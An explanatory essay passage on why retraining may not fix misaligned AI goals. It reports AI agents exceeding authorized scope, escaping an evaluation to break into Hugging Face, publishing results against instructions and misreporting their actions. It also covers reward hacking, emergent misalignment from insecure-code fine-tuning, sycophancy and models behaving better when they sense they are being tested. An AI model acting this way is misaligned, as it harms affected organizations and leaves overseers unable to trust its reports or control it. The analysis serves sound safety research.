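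The evidence that the repair worked is limited and comes from OpenAI, which replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It says that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and that those they missed were all low severity, but it gives no rates. It also says that the model doesn't always repeat the same behavior in a replay. OpenAI reported seeing no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since it had restored access. By the auditing calculation above, a few weeks without an incident would be weak evidence against a rare failure.

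One of the incidents did little harm but shows the limits of rollback. During an internal evaluation on a public benchmark, the model had instructions to report its results only inside the company, but it published them on a public website. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries used it. Pausing the model couldn't make the information private again. If the model had published customers' records or a dangerous design, the same quick response would have been too late.

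OpenAI has also held models back before public release. In August, Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that the company was pausing parts of its work on Astra, and said this might be the first public example of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of cybersecurity concerns.

In September, OpenAI decided not to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. During testing, the model went beyond the tasks users had authorized without checking back, and sometimes didn't accurately disclose what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

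The September decision was a check before release, so it didn't depend on catching failures in time or tolerating the first few. The model had become more skilled but worse at obeying limits, much as in goal failure. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model was better at finishing difficult tasks instead of giving up, and that Jain said it was hard to balance persistence with staying within limits. If training rewarded finishing a task even when the model overstepped those limits, the fault was in the reward, and this would be specification gaming instead of goal failure.

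Whether a check before release catches a wrong goal depends on the tests. If a goal failure occurs in one run out of 100,000, testers need about 300,000 ordinary runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. They need fewer runs if they build situations likely to provoke the failure. OpenAI did this after its agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation in July and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test, informed by that incident, of whether a model exceeds its permitted scope when a task is difficult or impossible. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

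Simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute gave the opposite ranking. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* has the figures for unauthorized attacks on simulated targets:

| Model | Exceeded its scope in OpenAI's test | Completed an unauthorized attack in the institute's simulations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Not given | 0% (fewer tests) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48% | 6.3% |
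| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

The two tests measure different things, so both results can be correct. The institute ran its simulations without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and cautioned that a model's awareness of being in a simulation may have influenced some of its behavior. Still, a developer that looked only at the test based on its last incident would have concluded that the problem was gone. Unfamiliar inputs cause this difficulty for any model, because a good result covers only the situations in the test and the model will encounter others in use.

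Transformer describes GPT-6 Astra as remarkably aware of being evaluated, which raises the concern that it behaves well in order to pass. If so, even a test with realistic tasks would overstate how well the model behaves in use. OpenAI's July post acknowledges that test conditions never perfectly match actual use, and concludes that developers need both tests before deployment and monitoring afterward. That is reasonable advice, but a model that could tell when it was being watched might behave well under both and still have a wrong goal.

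After the research model reached the chatbot on 20 September, OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Before resuming training on 1 October, six days after reporting the incident, it blocked internet access, had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times reports that by late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents. The company had been reviewing its models' past activity since July, so some of these organizations probably learned of an incident long after it happened.

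OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), this was nearly two months after the company scrapped GPT-6.1 to establish stronger safeguards. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. Monitoring helps people notice a failure sooner, and filters and blocked internet access reduce the damage a model can do. All of these can work without changing the model's goal.

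## What retraining does to a model's goals

Retraining changes the model itself, unlike filters and blocked internet access. For the news reader who bought a house, retraining is bound to work once there are enough new clicks, because a model that predicts those clicks as well as possible has by definition learned the new concept.

Labels are only evidence of what a model's designers want. Retraining a model that has the wrong goal makes it fit the labels better, but several goals may fit them equally well, and the labels may be wrong.

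### Two rules that fit the same examples

Suppose a shop uses an AI agent to decide refunds and wants it to refund customers whose goods arrived damaged. The agent has instead learned to refund anyone who sends a photo. One customer dislikes the color of her lamp and sends a photo of it, intact, and the agent refunds her. The staff notice and retrain the agent on many correctly labeled cases like the first four in this invented table.

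| Case | Correct decision | Rule: refund if the goods are damaged | Rule: refund if the customer reports damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken vase, customer reports damage and sends a photo | Refund | Refund | Refund |
| Broken vase, customer reports damage without a photo | Refund | Refund | Refund |
| Intact lamp, customer dislikes the color and sends a photo | No refund | No refund | No refund |
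| Intact shirt, customer ordered the wrong size | No refund | No refund | No refund |
| New: intact clock, customer falsely reports damage | No refund | No refund | Refund |

Retraining removes the photo rule, which gets the second and third cases wrong. The agent stops making the mistake that the staff noticed, and its error rate falls to zero. But both rules in the table have zero error on the retraining data, and 10,000 more cases of the same four kinds would not separate them. Bayes' rule for updating odds gives the reason:

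P(damage rule | data) / P(report rule | data) = P(damage rule) / P(report rule) × P(data | damage rule) / P(data | report rule)

The last ratio is 1, because both rules predict every label equally well. If the training method favored the report rule by 3 to 1 at the start, perhaps because a customer's words are easier to read than the condition of a clock, the odds are still 3 to 1 after retraining.

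Wrong labels do more harm than uninformative ones. Suppose the labeler reads only the customers' messages, and 2% of all cases are false reports of damage, which the labeler marks "refund". An agent that gives refunds for actual damage then has a measured error of 2%, while an agent that gives refunds for reported damage has none. Retraining pushes the correct agent toward the wrong rule, and does so more reliably with more data, while an error-based detector would record an improvement.

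This is a form of specification gaming, which language model researchers usually call reward hacking. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), developers have to compress what people value into something much simpler, such as a single score or a pass-or-fail check. If so, better labels can narrow the gap between the reward and the goal but won't close it.

### An update that made ChatGPT too agreeable

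In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals that rate the model's answers. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from the same week, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

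Before release, the new model did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests, including those of its behavior. It also did well in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their ratings, preferences and usage. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and others worried about its tone and style. OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the trial seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

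The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which the training had just begun to reward. A model that has learned to get approval will do well on a test that measures approval, just as the refund agent satisfies a labeler who reads only the messages.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began returning to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI doesn't identify which signal made the problem clear, so the episode is good evidence for monitoring after release but not for any particular monitoring method.

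The update changed the model, and this was not concept drift. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that users had begun to ask different questions, or that flattery had become a better answer to the old ones. Retraining on the latest ratings in response to the alarm would have used the same flawed signal again. By Shah and colleagues' distinction, the episode was closer to specification gaming than to goal misgeneralization, because the reward favored the unwanted behavior.

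Restoring the old version removed the excess sycophancy but did not end sycophancy in chatbots. The programmer Simon Willison quoted a 2026 study by Anthropic, which makes Claude, of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behavior in 9% of the conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

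### Narrow training and broad misbehavior

The April ratings made GPT-4o worse in roughly the way one would expect from rewarding approval. Retraining can also produce faults that appear nowhere in the training examples. The best-known demonstration is a 2025 experiment by Betley and co-authors, which *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends.

Betley and co-authors fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further, on 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flawed code, and the answers did not warn them. Afterward, on subjects unrelated to programming, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. On a set of open-ended questions, a second language model rated about 20% of its answers as misaligned,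 meaning that they conflicted with human values. The share rose to 65% when the researchers worded the prompts to resemble a coding task. They named the effect emergent misalignment.

Two control experiments tested whether programming data in general, or insecure code in general, was enough to cause it:

| Fine-tuning data | What users asked for | What the answers contained | Broad misalignment |
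|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Ordinary coding help | Insecure code, no warning | About 20% of answers |
| Secure | The same coding help | Secure code | Not found |
| Educational | Insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class | The same insecure code | Not found |

The educational control suggests that the code alone did not cause the change. Its answers contained the same insecure code, but the requests gave an innocent reason for it. Betley and co-authors concluded that the model generalized from what the answers implied about the assistant's intentions.

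Later tests weakened the evidence from this control. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a newer model, GPT-4.1, on the educational data. It gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompts mentioned preparing materials for a class. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both conditions. GPT-4o showed little of this effect, at 0.3%.

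Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same pattern in further subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Fine-tuning on wrong advice in any one of them produced broad misalignment, and fine-tuning on correct advice did not. A GPT-4o fine-tuned on bad car-maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Reinforcement learning had a similar effect on OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini when a grader rewarded inaccurate answers, even though the model received only scores, not examples of bad answers.

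Wang and colleagues' explanation resembles the refund case. "Write insecure code when asked for Python" and "act like a person who doesn't care about harming others" both fit all 6,000 examples. A language model's training text includes a great deal by and about unpleasant people, so the model has already learned the second pattern. Wang and colleagues compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning and found a feature that responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) therefore recommends asking what sort of person would excel at the training task and how that person would behave elsewhere.

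*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing the format of the training data from advice to coding, or the reverse, greatly reduced misalignment even though the content stayed the same. So a developer cannot tell from the content of the examples alone how far their effect will spread.

### Reward hacking as a cause

Betley's team wrote the bad examples on purpose, but a developer is more likely to reward bad behavior by accident, for instance when a coding model passes automatic tests without solving the problem. The loop records a success and trains the model to do it again. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models which learned such tricks in the company's real training environments also behaved in misaligned ways on unrelated tests.

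Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) tried to reproduce this at the UK's AI Security Institute with four openly available models, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. In one setup, the prompt described weaknesses in the tests and told the model not to exploit them, but all four models learned to do so in most runs because that earned the reward. In another, the models learned about the weaknesses from about 70,000 artificial documents, and only two of the four exploited them.

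Broader misalignment was much less consistent. In the setup with documents alone, the models that had learned to cheat had average misalignment rates of 5.7% to 12.8% across six tests. The model with the highest average misbehaved in 65% of runs on one test, which accounts for 10.8 of its 12.8 points. A comparison model that had the same training without the exploitable weaknesses also became slightly more misaligned. Wang and colleagues found no broad misalignment in a model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems, though it became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight.

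Reward hacking is well established and easy to produce. Whether it spreads into general misbehavior seems to depend on the model and on training details that researchers have not yet identified. Even if it doesn't spread, each round of retraining on flawed tests reinforces the cheating.

### How far further training reverses the change

The same experiments are encouraging for the detect-and-retrain loop. After insecure code had misaligned GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on secure code, and about 120 examples were enough to reduce misaligned answers to 0.1%, a single ambiguous case. Correct health advice, though unrelated to code, worked nearly as well, reducing them to 0.5%. The effects of a few good examples can spread as widely as those of bad ones, presumably because good examples strengthen a different character that the model has already learned.

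Retraining did not fully repair the models. The model retrained on health advice lost the broad misbehavior but still wrote more insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Some kinds of misbehavior had not returned to their starting levels after 180 training steps. Wang and colleagues caution that the results apply to this type of misalignment and not to all misaligned behavior.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that retraining repaired a misaligned model even with unsafe data. The researchers retrained the model on 800 of the unsafe examples that had misaligned it, but this time they trained it to match the probabilities that a well-behaved teacher model gave to each possible next word. Misalignment fell to nearly zero. Since the text was the same, the change came from the teacher's probabilities, which serve as the labels here.

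Others doubt how quickly or deeply such training works. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternated good and bad financial advice in training a 14-billion-parameter model. At first, 40 good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment, and a second round of bad advice had no effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. The study covers one small model, but it shows that a repair can depend on a property of the data that nobody intended to teach.

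A model can also pass the usual tests and misbehave in situations that resemble its bad training data. Dubiński and colleagues tested two common remedies on GPT-4o, mixing benign conversations into the insecure code and training on benign conversations afterward. They asked the same eight questions with and without an instruction to format the answer as Python code:

| Training | Misaligned answers, ordinary prompt | Misaligned answers, code-format prompt |
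|---|---|---|
| Mixture with 20% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Mixture with 90% insecure code | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 benign examples | Near zero | 0.41% |

Training on good data afterward worked far better than mixing it in. The remaining 0.41% is roughly ten answers in 2,400, though the original GPT-4o gave none. The mixtures are more worrying because a developer who retrains on all past data, the approach that produced the best random forests in the streaming experiments, also keeps any bad examples in it.

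Dubiński and colleagues report that in Anthropic's study, safety training on chat-like conversations removed the misalignment in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests where the model acted as an agent. The retraining corrected the model mainly in the kind of situation it covered. This resembles what drift researchers call a recurring concept. The old behavior stays in the model and returns when inputs are similar to the old data, though here its return is unwanted.

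Preventing the change is not reliable either. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) restrained some internal features linked to misalignment while a model trained on harmful data. This worked for one pass through the data, but misalignment reappeared when training continued.

### When the model responds to the check

Some models behave differently when they infer that someone is training or testing them. The framing in concept drift surveys can't account for this because it treats a model's faults as the same whether or not anyone is checking for them.

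If a model behaves differently when a situation looks like a test, its error rate in tests can differ from its error rate in use. Running more tests gives a more precise estimate of the error rate in tests, but no information about how much the two rates differ. Even after 300,000 test runs without a failure, the model could still fail once in 100 runs in use.

An operator can correct a model only in situations that somebody checks. In those situations, the rules "do what the designers want" and "do what the designers want in situations like the ones they check" require the same behavior. Each correction therefore removes a visible failure, as with the refund agent's photo rule, without favoring the first rule over the second. This can happen even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone. Dubiński's models misbehaved more when a prompt resembled their training data, an association they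 had learned from ordinary fine-tuning.

Drift researchers already study opponents, such as spammers who reword their messages to get past a filter. The filter's operator can trust that it is not deceptive, and looks for the opponent in the data. When the concern is a model's goals, the misleading evidence comes from the model itself. A fall in measured errors after an update could mean that the goal has improved or that the model has become better at recognizing when it is being checked. Reviewing random samples of ordinary use gives better evidence than a separate test, as long as the model cannot tell the sampled cases from the rest.

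### What a better update would need

In the refund example, the shop could separate the two rules by adding cases in which a customer falsely reports damage to an intact item, labeled by someone who has inspected the item. If these cases make up 1% of the retraining data, the report rule has an error of 1% and the damage rule has none. A single such case among 10,000 would barely change the average error, and the model might learn it as an exception for clocks, so the cases have to be numerous and varied. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of the training levels corrected much of the agent's tendency to ignore it.

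But someone must think of the proxy first. One way to look for it is to train several models on the same data and ask people to judge the inputs on which the models disagree. Ensembles in drift research already produce such disagreements. However, models with similar training may share a proxy, and then they will agree on the wrong answer.

A developer also needs an earlier version it has reason to trust. OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update within about a day because the previous model was still available and millions of people had used it. Going back helps only if the fault came with the update, because a model that has had the wrong goal since its original training has it in every stored version. An old version may also be out of date. For example, last year's fraud filter would miss this year's scams. In that case, the developer can retrain the trusted version on the new data without the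 suspect examples or reward, which requires a record of what went into each update.

The same record helps with testing, because a developer who doesn't know which training data were bad is unlikely to guess the prompts that trigger the bad behavior, as Dubiński and colleagues point out. Tests limited to the retrained task would miss most of what happened in these experiments. A test of programming skill does not reveal that a model recommends bank robbery, and OpenAI's tests in April 2025 did not cover flattery. After an update, the developer should test the model on unrelated subjects and with prompts that imitate the format of the new training data.

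Looking inside the model may give earlier warning than ordinary tests. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures of good and bad data, the feature linked to questionable characters became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the tests still showed no misalignment. But the researchers already knew which misbehavior they were looking for and had found the feature by studying models that showed it.

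Testing each new version takes time. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, so it had time to test each one for days. A streaming system that updates its model after every example and receives 10,000 examples a day produces 10,000 versions a day. Its operator can test only a few of them, so the model in use is nearly always untested.
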